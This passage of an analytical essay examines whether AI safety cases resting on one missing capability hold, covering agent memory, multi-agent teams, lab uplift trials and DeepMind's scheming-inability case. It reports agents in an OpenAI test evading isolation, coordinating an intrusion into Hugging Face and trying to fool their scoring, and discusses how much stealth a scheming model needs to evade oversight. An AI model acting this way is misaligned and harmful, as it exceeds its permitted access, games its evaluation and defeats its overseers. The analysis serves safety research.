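Reddy also compared agents with and without external memory, all using the same model, gpt-5-mini, with no retraining. On 50 household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld, the agents with memory completed between 47 and 49, depending on how they chose which records to keep. The agent without memory completed 39. External memory removed most of the failures, although 50 tasks are too few to measure the size of the benefit precisely.

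*Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026) kept the models and budgets fixed and removed one of an agent's two layers of notes at a time. Removing either layer made the agent use more tokens to store and retrieve information. Removing part of a memory system doesn't necessarily save work, because the agent may have to search more for what it needs.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested a larger change on GPT-5.6 Sol, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The benchmark is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

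OpenAI kept the private reasoning in the history and replaced deletion with *compaction*, which summarises a long history so that the model can continue. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI says the model wrote less because it no longer had to work out the game afresh on every turn. OpenAI was testing its own product, and it reported one combined result for the two changes.

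François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, largely accepted the method. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to harnesses built for the benchmark, but not to general settings that every customer can use.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize ran a similar comparison in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

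Astra took competent notes, using a compact shorthand it invented to record objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", listed a sequence of changes to two mechanisms in a game.

The two best scores come from different settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. At the same setting, the harnesses' scores differ by 36 to 81 points.

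| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Both differences ARC Prize describes affect what the model keeps from one turn to the next, so memory, broadly defined, probably explains most of the gap. More computation doesn't explain it, because the Provider Adapter runs cost less at every setting and used 49% fewer tokens on the games both harnesses solved.

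However, the comparison is between two kinds of memory, since the Standard harness also lets the model keep notes. ARC Prize didn't test the two changes separately, so it's unknown how many points come from preserved reasoning and how many from compaction. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the gap is still 61.5 points. This suggests that how the harness handles older history matters a great deal.

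Part of the gap may also come from training. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in the history, so the Standard harness puts Astra in an unfamiliar situation. A model trained to work from its own notes might show a smaller gap.

The scores measure how efficiently the model plays compared with people, not the share of games it solves, so a model that finishes a game in too many moves loses points. ARC Prize reports single runs instead of averages, which may be why the Standard score is lower at low effort than at none. But chance is unlikely to explain a gap that exceeds 35 points at all six settings.

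Comparing models across different harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize is right to rank models on a common harness, but the higher score is the relevant one for a safety argument, because someone who wants to cause harm will use whichever harness works best.

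### More time in place of a better harness

A gap between harnesses can also come from speed. Buchanan and colleagues studied Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. They compared Codex, OpenAI's own harness, with Terminus-2, a common harness that works with models from any company. Within the usual time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with Codex, but the gap closed when agents had up to 32 times as long. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

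With the slower harness, the models could do most of the same tasks but often ran out of time. Across the harnesses in the study, more than half the failed attempts ended at the time limit. A developer who tested GPT-5.4 only with Terminus-2 and the usual limits would have underestimated it by about 20 points, and an attacker could have made up the difference by giving the model more time.

Terminus-2 summarises the history when the context window is nearly full, and Codex manages the context in its own way. Neither harness resembles an agent that loses its earlier reasoning after every action, so this study doesn't show that memory is unimportant.

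It is unclear whether more time would close the gap on ARC-AGI-3. With the Standard harness, raising the effort from low to max lifted Astra's score from 17.5% to 62.7%, so thinking harder on each turn seems to compensate for some of what the model has lost. But ARC Prize did not test larger budgets, and the Standard runs were already the more expensive ones. More time also can't undo wasted moves, which lower the score however long the model thinks afterwards.

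### Any computation, in principle

Computer scientists can state precisely which limit external memory removes. A model is equivalent to a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of possible states, if it reads a bounded amount of text, always gives the same output for the same input and keeps nothing between calls. Some simple tasks, such as checking whether a text contains as many a's as b's, are impossible for such a machine if the text can be any length.

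*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proved that adding a memory that the model can read and write removes this limit. The proof uses Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, with its weights unchanged. A simple program fetches a prompt from memory, fills in any stored values it refers to and sends it to the model. The program then saves the values from the model's answer to memory. One of these values determines the next prompt, and the cycle repeats until the program reaches an instruction to halt.

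Schuurmans wrote prompts that make this system imitate a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can carry out any algorithm by reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. The machine he chose has 15 states and two symbols. One state acts the same way whichever symbol it reads, so there are only 29 prompts to check. With randomness switched off, the model answered all 29 correctly. A computation of any length will be correct if each of its steps is.

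Schuurmans limited the surrounding program to simple text matching and counting so that the language model would do the essential work. A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), still describes this outside help as a weakness of the proof. It argues that language models can be computationally universal without external memory, although it notes that such additions have practical benefits.

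The proof assumes unlimited memory and time. Each call to the model advances the imitated machine by one step, which changes at most one symbol on the tape. If a call takes a second, a million steps take nearly 12 days, and a machine this simple can need far more steps than that for even a modest calculation.

The proof also requires every step to be correct. Schuurmans could guarantee this by checking all 29 of his prompts, but an agent on a real task constantly meets new ones. An agent that made one fatal mistake per 10,000 steps on average would get through 100,000 steps without one in only about 1 of 22,000 tries. Even with his 29 prompts, Schuurmans called the model's behaviour brittle. Some other models failed, and he couldn't get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else".

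Finally, a universal machine can run any program, but somebody has to supply the program. An ordinary laptop is universal in the same sense, apart from its finite memory, but universality alone doesn't enable it to plan a cyberattack. The theorem therefore shows that a finite window doesn't make any computation impossible for an agent with notes, but it can't be used to estimate what such an agent will accomplish in a week.

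### Skills that need practice

Notes work best for facts, plans and lessons that can be put into words. A learner driver who keeps failing her test could write down everything the examiner tells her. Reading the list before the next test would remind her to check her mirrors, but it wouldn't help much with parallel parking, which depends on a feel for the car that she can only get by practising.

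A model's weights don't change while it works, so it can't practise in this sense during a task. It may read a note about its last mistake, but its underlying skills are the same on the next attempt, so a better note won't help if it can't do what the note recommends.

In *MLS-Bench*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found signs of this limit in research. They asked models to invent machine-learning methods that work in several settings, and gave them the code of the best existing methods. They then added web search, detailed explanations from the original papers, or background from textbooks. These additions generally brought modest gains, and models gained as much by testing and revising their proposals. Lyu and colleagues concluded that the models had enough knowledge but were poor at turning it into ideas they could test. Newer models may use the same material better.

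A model can save some skills in its notes as programs. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, the model built tools for individual games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. A saved program works the same way every time, so the model doesn't have to master the skill itself. This works when someone can specify the skill exactly, as in a game with fixed rules, but it is much harder to write a program that judges whether a research idea is promising or whether a laboratory sample looks right.

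Developers can also let a model practise by changing its weights. Lyu and colleagues tried this during the task itself, training a 35-billion-parameter model on the results of its own experiments. On the two tasks tested, its scores held up or improved in the visible settings but fell in the hidden one. Training on records from many more tasks might produce a skill that carries over. Anyone with the weights can attempt this, and testers who had shown that the original model lacked the skill would then have to test the new one.

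## Other agents and people in place of a missing ability

A language model that can't practise a skill during a task may still be able to complete the task if it can pass that part of the work to another model or a person who already has the skill. Testing the model alone can't show what the two could do together.

### What a group can do together

A group's capabilities are the *union* of its members' capabilities, meaning everything that at least one member can do. In the earlier example with recall, search, planning and verification, suppose one model can only search and another can only verify. Neither can complete any of the three routes alone, but together they can complete {S, V}. Even if a developer proved that the first model can't recall, plan or verify, they would be wrong to conclude that nobody could use it to reach the outcome. To rule the outcome out, a blocking set has to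 be missing from the whole group, which includes the model's users and any other models they can get.

The union of the members' abilities describes a group that works together perfectly. Real members have to pass work to each other, and any handover can fail. If a task takes ten handovers and each one independently works 95% of the time, all ten work about 60% of the time. A group can therefore have every ability that a route requires and still often fail.

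Copies of one model with the same tools add no abilities that a single copy lacks, but they do add working time, independent attempts and separate context windows. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves in *PACE* that if all agents start with the same information and get none from outside, discussion can't give them more information about the answer. Discussion may still help, because a model doesn't draw every conclusion from what it reads, but more thinking by a single agent might help too.

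When agents hold different information, the group may know something that no smaller part of it knows. Suppose three agents each see a different coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Answering requires all three results, and someone who knows only one or two can do no better than guess. A tester who questioned the agents one at a time or in pairs would find no sign that all three together could answer it.

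### One agent against a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated among themselves, and the fourth combined a lead agent with debate. The single agent was allowed as many steps as the whole team combined.

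| Task | One agent's score | Best team's score | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

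The changes are relative to the single agent's score. They average −0.3% across all benchmarks and team designs, but that average combines large gains and large losses. The small differences on the command-line and software tasks mean little, because each model attempted only 20 tasks of each kind.

The financial work was easy to split among agents. One could study the news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and the lead agent then combined their findings. In most of the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted it. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary.

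Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Inability arguments rest on low scores, so they concern the tasks where a team is more likely to help. But the web research results show that a team doesn't always help when a single agent scores low.

Although the teams and the single agent were matched on number of steps, Kim and colleagues estimate that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes that a team's loss is convincing if the single agent used no more resources than the team, and that a team's gain is convincing only if the single agent used at least as many. By this rule, the losses in Minecraft are convincing, but some of the gain in financial analysis may have come from the extra tokens.

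Later studies that matched computation more closely mostly favour the single agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave the single agent and the team the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require linking several facts, and the single agent consistently did as well or better. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) allowed each the same number of model calls and found a 1.5-point advantage for the team, which could easily be due to chance. Even with two to three times the computation, the team only matched the single agent.

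In his audit of nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than single agents that got repeated attempts or a matched budget. Comparing a team with one agent that answers only once can mislead. In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, five agents that debated scored 71.5%, against 67.0% for one agent answering once. But a simple vote on the five agents' answers from before the debate scored 74.7%, so the debate lowered the score.

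These results measure efficiency at equal compute. Someone with enough money can use more compute, and a group that wastes most of its tokens can still finish a task that a single agent can't. In Kim and colleagues' main comparison, each team also consisted of copies of one model, so the scores above show the effect of dividing work among similar agents. They don't show what happens when one member has an ability that the others lack, which is the case that matters most for a limit on one ability.

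### What gets lost in discussion

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) measures how much accuracy drops when facts are split among agents. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted for one. The facts that all four shared pointed to the wrong option, but combining them with the facts that each agent held alone pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, while groups of other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

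The coordination loss was therefore over 60 percentage points for most models and about 15 for Mythos 5. A developer who relied on agents' poor teamwork to block a route would have to measure this loss again for every new model.

Discussion can also persuade agents to give up right answers. Suppose that each round corrects a wrong agent with probability a and misleads a right one with probability b. The share of agents with the right answer then moves towards

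a/(a + b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, that is about 67%. A group that starts with 50% of its agents right improves to 55% after one round, while a group that starts at 80% falls to 76%. The formula comes from *PACE* and assumes that a and b don't depend on how many other agents are right, which is unlikely in a real discussion. It still helps explain why debate can improve weak groups and harm strong ones.

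Teams do better when their members don't depend on each other's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built tools, specialised and chose where to look. With Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned to part of the projects' core code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the forum group found were outside that core code, and within it the two methods were about equally efficient. But only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the separate agents' results would have been a poor guide to what agents using the same model could find as a group.

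In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game for the web. The newer models combined their code much more successfully than the older ones, but all of the games were bad. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games. Adding more agents couldn't supply an ability that none of them had, though adding one human designer might have.

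### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other. But according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board within five days, and about 700 took part in the attack.

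The agents divided the work without any human telling them to. One became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents it chose often passed part of the work on. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that started with this coordinator. Other agents looked for agents with little of their budget left and recruited them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but might teach the group something.

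METR concluded that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones alone. Certain experiments almost necessarily require a second agent, to observe what happens after the first agent's run has ended.

The incident also can't show how much the cooperation helped, because there was no comparison group with the same number of agents and the same budget but no board. METR acknowledges that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents, and during the period it studied, they never achieved their main aim, a general way to fool the test's scoring. The incident does show that agents can organise themselves on this scale when nobody has planned for it, so testing each agent in isolation may not match the conditions it will work in.

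### People and models together

People can supply what models most obviously lack, such as hands, equipment and permission to enter a building. CSIS describes research from August 2026 in which specialised models proposed thousands of bacteriophage genomes. Expert researchers made and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked. The researchers relied on the models for the designs and did the laboratory work that the models couldn't do.

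*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing people alone, the model alone and both together. It defines *uplift* as the combined performance divided by the people's performance alone, and *synergy* as the combined performance divided by the better of the two separate performances. If people succeed 10% of the time, the model 20% and the pair 30%, the uplift is 3 and the synergy is 1.5. When people can't do the task at all without the model, the uplift is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible for them.

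### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial of 153 people mentioned earlier, which measured uplift in a real laboratory. The participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

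Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

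Four people with models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three. A difference this small could easily be chance. The group with models did better at growing cells: 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further through the tasks, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

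Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after the trial. They estimate that access to the models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

### How much hands-on skill explains

These results are consistent with hands-on skill being the bottleneck. Suppose, using invented numbers that resemble the trial's result, that people with internet access find the right procedure 70% of the time but carry it out properly only 10% of the time, so that 7% succeed. If a perfect adviser gave everyone the right procedure, still only 10% would succeed. A trial of this size would usually miss that 1.4-fold uplift. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows movements that are hard to describe in text.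 People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Growing cells was expected to depend heavily on hands-on skill, yet more than half of the people working without models managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for it, so bad advice was also a barrier.

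The trial also does not rule out a sizeable benefit. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish. At the completion rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For the core tasks, the data are compatible with an uplift of up to 2.62-fold, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%. The results do make an average uplift of fivefold unlikely for these models and users. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning studies around the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and give fivefold as an example.

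Newer models might help more. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology tasks done at a computer. These tasks don't require manual skill, so the study doesn't contradict the laboratory result, but it suggests that poor advice will be less of an obstacle than it was in 2025.

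The review adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the benefit, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice.

The trial also blocked email and messaging so that participants could not get outside help. This made the effect of the models easier to isolate, but it removed the simplest substitute for hands-on skill, which is finding someone who has it. A trained technician who follows a model's instructions might succeed where both the model and the novice fail, and the trial did not test that combination.

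Robots can also do some of the handwork. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology tasks for agents, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA. This was a single procedure in an equipped laboratory, whereas growing cells for weeks requires many more judgments about whether they look healthy. But most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' study failed at DNA assembly, and the robot did it without bench training.

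## Whether dangerous outcomes usually have several routes

A safety argument based on one missing ability holds only if every route to the harm requires that ability. Nobody has counted the routes to a catastrophe, so people judge such arguments by a general expectation. Some expect a capable system or a determined person to find another route whenever one is blocked, while others expect large harms to be so difficult that a single missing step prevents them. Each expectation has a respectable theory behind it and is right about some kinds of harm.

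### Reasons to expect many routes

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks much as people do, but far faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds working together, and a quality superintelligence is cleverer than people. Bostrom also distinguished a system's direct reach, which is what it can already do, from its *indirect reach*, which includes what it could do with technology it would first have to invent. He argued that all three forms have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually build the other two.

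The same reasoning applies to smaller gaps. If a system can acquire an ability it lacks, every route that uses the ability has a longer version that starts with acquiring it. The daughter who can't drive could take lessons, and a model that lacks a skill might train a successor that has it.

Indirect reach includes any ability a system could eventually acquire, however long that takes. Bostrom remarked that human intelligence has the same indirect reach as superintelligence, provided that people can one day build a superintelligence of some kind. By that standard, hardly any ability is out of anyone's reach. But an ability can come too late to be useful, as when someone needs to drive to a party on Saturday and driving lessons take months. Indirect reach defeats a limit only if the system can acquire the missing ability before anyone intervenes and already has what it needs to do so, such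 as access to a data centre.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, described a related problem he called the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose programmers discover that an AI system plans to reach its goal in an unacceptable way, and they forbid plans of that kind. The system still has the same goal, so it switches to the best plan that the rule doesn't cover. That plan will often closely resemble the forbidden one and share its faults. Similarly, if parents forbid their daughter to take the car or the bus to a party, but she still wants to go, she may get a ride on a friend's scooter.

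Yudkowsky's argument is about which plans a system will choose, whereas a single-capability bound limits what it can do. The argument holds only if the system has a lasting aim, searches widely for ways to achieve that aim, and has another workable plan available. If the forbidden plan was the only one that worked, the system will try something else and fail. The argument therefore can't establish that a harm has many routes, but it does imply that when there are several, closing the most obvious one may achieve very little against a system or a person with a fixed aim.

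### Reasons to expect a bottleneck

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal called an O-ring. The economist Michael Kremer took the accident as his model in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He considered production processes made up of many tasks, in which a mistake in one task can ruin the whole product. If q is the quality of the work on a task, on a scale from 0 to 1, the value of the product is proportional to

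q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If ten tasks each score 0.95, their product is 0.60. If one task's score falls to 0.1, the product falls to 0.06, and perfect scores on the other nine would raise it only to 0.1. Multiplication has an elasticity of substitution of 1, which would ordinarily let higher scores on some tasks compensate without limit for a low score on another. Here no task can score above 1, so the product can't exceed the lowest score.

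To explain why small differences in skill go with large differences in wages and output between countries, Kremer assumed that a firm can't replace one excellent worker with several mediocre ones. The assumption suits a surgeon or a shuttle engineer, but it fails for any task that someone can attempt many times and check, because enough unreliable attempts can then substitute for one reliable attempt.

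The O-ring argument also assumes that the list of tasks is fixed and that each task has to go well. An invented example shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose a harm takes ten steps, and a system has a 50% chance of being able to use any given method for a step, independently of the other methods. The table compares three ways methods might be available.

| Methods available | Number of routes | Chance that at least one route is open |
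|---|---|---|
| Ten complete recipes that don't mix | 10 | About 1% |
| Ten methods for every step, in any combination | 10 billion | About 99% |
| Ten methods for nine of the steps, one method for the other | 1 billion | About 50% |

The first two rows use the same hundred methods. Arranging them as ten complete recipes hardly helps, because each recipe is likely to fail at some step. Success becomes almost certain when the ten methods for each step are interchangeable, because a failure at one step no longer wastes the work on the others. The third row still has a billion routes, but they all share a step with only one method, and the chance of success falls to zero if that method is unavailable.

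Expecting many routes therefore means assuming that every step has substitutes, since a single step without one is a bottleneck. But anyone who relies on a bottleneck has to identify that step and give a reason to believe that no substitute exists. Saying that no substitute is known is a weaker claim, and it may later become false. Hands-on laboratory skill looked like a bottleneck in the trial with novices, but a robot could already do one of the harder tasks.

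Whether a step is necessary also depends on how broadly it is described. A nuclear weapon doesn't require highly enriched uranium, because plutonium also works. It does require some fissile material, and has since 1945. The broader description is accurate, but it means inspectors have two materials to guard. The problem is worse with AI. If a harm supposedly requires the model to know a particular fact, that requirement is easy to test and easy to get around. Most harms almost certainly do require the model to be able to find things out, but every useful model has that ability.

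### Building something and breaking something

The Challenger launch needed a very large number of parts to work, so the failure of one seal was enough to cause disaster. When an outcome depends on many conditions all being met, it can be prevented by making any one of them fail. Each bottleneck for people who want a complicated system to work is therefore a possible route for people who want to stop it.

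This suggests that dangers divide roughly by who faces the O-ring problem. Someone making a new pathogen faces it because they have to get a complicated thing to work, but when an attacker tries to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital faces it because it has to keep a complicated thing working. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) describes the same asymmetry in terrorism, where a government has to protect every target but terrorists can concentrate on one weak point. The IRA described this advantage after it narrowly failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, writing that it needed to be lucky only once.

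The categories overlap considerably. Engineers build in backups to keep one failure from bringing down the whole system, so an attacker has to cause several failures together. A cyberattack also has parts that must work, such as the exploit. Some things can be built in several ways.

Whatever kind of harm starts it, a very large catastrophe requires later steps to succeed as well as the first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the path to human extinction into stages: a hazardous process has real effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and survival or recovery fails. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each transition must be justified separately, because people live in many places and adapt to severe disruption. But the first stage can happen in several ways, including through a misaligned system, deliberate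 misuse, a careless organisation or competition between developers. Blocking one essential step lowers the risk from that pathway, they write, but anyone making a claim about the overall risk must also examine the alternatives.

Their analysis is conceptual and gives no probabilities, so it can't settle how many routes there are, but it does suggest where they may converge. Misuse and misalignment need different abilities at the start, but either ends in extinction only if other people fail to stop the damage and then fail to recover from it. These late stages are better candidates for a bottleneck than most abilities of an AI model, and they depend heavily on what society does. Not every route goes through them, however. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a separate pathway in which people gradually hand over decisions until they can't take them back, without any single disaster.

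### DeepMind's two requirements

Google DeepMind has published a necessity premise clearly enough for outsiders to challenge it. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at the company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend.

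DeepMind claimed that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. The first is *stealth*, the ability to act without the people in charge noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. The second is at least basic *situational awareness*, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, along with the ability to use that knowledge. If DeepMind is right, every route to severe harm contains both abilities, so each is a blocking set by itself, and a model that lacks either one is safe.

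This gives the argument two chances to succeed. Suppose someone is 80% confident in each of four premises: that stealth is necessary, that the model lacks stealth, that situational awareness is necessary, and that the model lacks situational awareness. If the premises are independent, each half of the argument has a 64% chance of being sound, and there is an 87% chance that at least one half is sound.

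However, both halves depend on tests, and both would mislead if the testers failed to bring out what the model can do or if the model deliberately did badly. If the two shortfall premises are always either both true or both false, the figure drops from 87% to 77%. The second necessity premise still helps in that case, but the second set of tests adds nothing.

### What the external reviewers found

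Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published an independent assessment, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, in April 2026. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with only limited contact with DeepMind. They praised the company for stating its argument so explicitly and releasing its tests, but couldn't tell whether it had used the argument to decide on a release or had meant it as research.

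The reviewers judged that DeepMind's evidence didn't adequately support the necessity premises. For situational awareness, the company appealed to expert consensus and cited two works. Barrett and colleagues found that these works support only the weaker claim that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, and don't specify how much. One of them also describes ways a system can go wrong without any situational awareness.

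DeepMind based its argument about stealth on an analogy with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed. The reviewers found no case studies or formal threat analysis supporting this claim, and they offered two counterexamples.

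On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital began using faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single change got through the normal checks, without any concealment, at a company with access to something important.

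Knight Capital isn't a counterexample under the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. DeepMind hadn't defined the term precisely, so the reviewers set a threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight lost less than $500 million, nobody died, and the firm itself bore the loss.

The CrowdStrike outage probably qualifies. The reviewers put the loss in the UK alone at $2 billion or more. The article they cite gives an upper estimate of "up to £2.3bn", but the outage also affected many other countries. DeepMind might still disagree about the threshold. In the company's wider account of its safety approach, Shah and colleagues described severe harms as those that significantly harm humanity, and left the exact level to society. An outage from which most businesses recovered within days or weeks may not be severe enough.

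Both incidents were also accidents, and everyone involved tried to limit the damage once it began. A person or a model that wanted the damage would at least have had to hide that aim from colleagues beforehand, so the incidents don't show that a scheming model could do without stealth. But one bad change can pass ordinary checks and cause enormous losses, as these did, so "the level of the most skilled humans" seems to overestimate how much stealth a scheming model would need.

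Accidents count against some versions of DeepMind's claim but not others. One of its supporting claims is that humans under default oversight can't cause severe harm. That claim isn't limited to intentional harm, so the CrowdStrike outage contradicts it as written. The headline claim is similarly broad, since it rules out severe harm from the model "even if it was misaligned". But most of the paper is about harm through scheming, and accidents don't count against a claim about scheming.

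The reviewers' other objections also apply to the narrower claim. A model with little situational awareness might not need more, because its instructions, saved notes and tools can supply facts about where it is running. The reviewers modelled a realistic deployment with eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, and noted that DeepMind had tested only the language model at the centre. As with search and notes, limiting what the model knows unaided only weakly limits the whole system.

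DeepMind listed several reasons a model might need less stealth than a person. A model may work faster than people can check, have more opportunities to do damage, or be so good at something else, such as programming, that reviewers can't follow what it has done. Each of these advantages compensates for weaker stealth and so lowers the level of stealth that counts as safe, though the model would still need some.

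Barrett and colleagues recommended that DeepMind show that a model lacks both stealth and situational awareness, rather than just one. This would work if some routes used only stealth and the rest used only situational awareness, because lacking both would then block every route. But the CrowdStrike outage involved neither. If such accidents count as routes, even a model that lacked both abilities could cause severe harm. Their separate recommendation, to narrow the headline claim to the harm that the argument covers, would deal with these accidents better.

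They also judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't do the particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tasks followed one pattern, so together the eleven provided much less evidence than independent tasks would have.

DeepMind meant the shortfall premise to hold only for the model's immediate successors within four months, a period that ended in 2025. Developers are working to increase situational awareness because it makes agents more useful. The necessity premise has no time limit, and a later safety case could use it again with new tests. The evidence so far makes it plausible that a scheming model needs some stealth, at least where people are watching and able to intervene, but gives much less support to the claim that it needs as much as the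 most skilled humans have.

### Metal detectors and other attacks

Other fields have measured what happens after one route closes. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, after a wave of hijackings, and economists have studied the effects on terrorism ever since.

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) combines two methods to analyze quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. A *vector autoregression* predicts the number of attacks of each type from earlier numbers of every type, so it can detect whether kidnappings tend to rise after hijackings fall. An *intervention analysis* adds a term for each policy, which switches on when the policy begins, and estimates how far the numbers shift from what the earlier pattern would predict.

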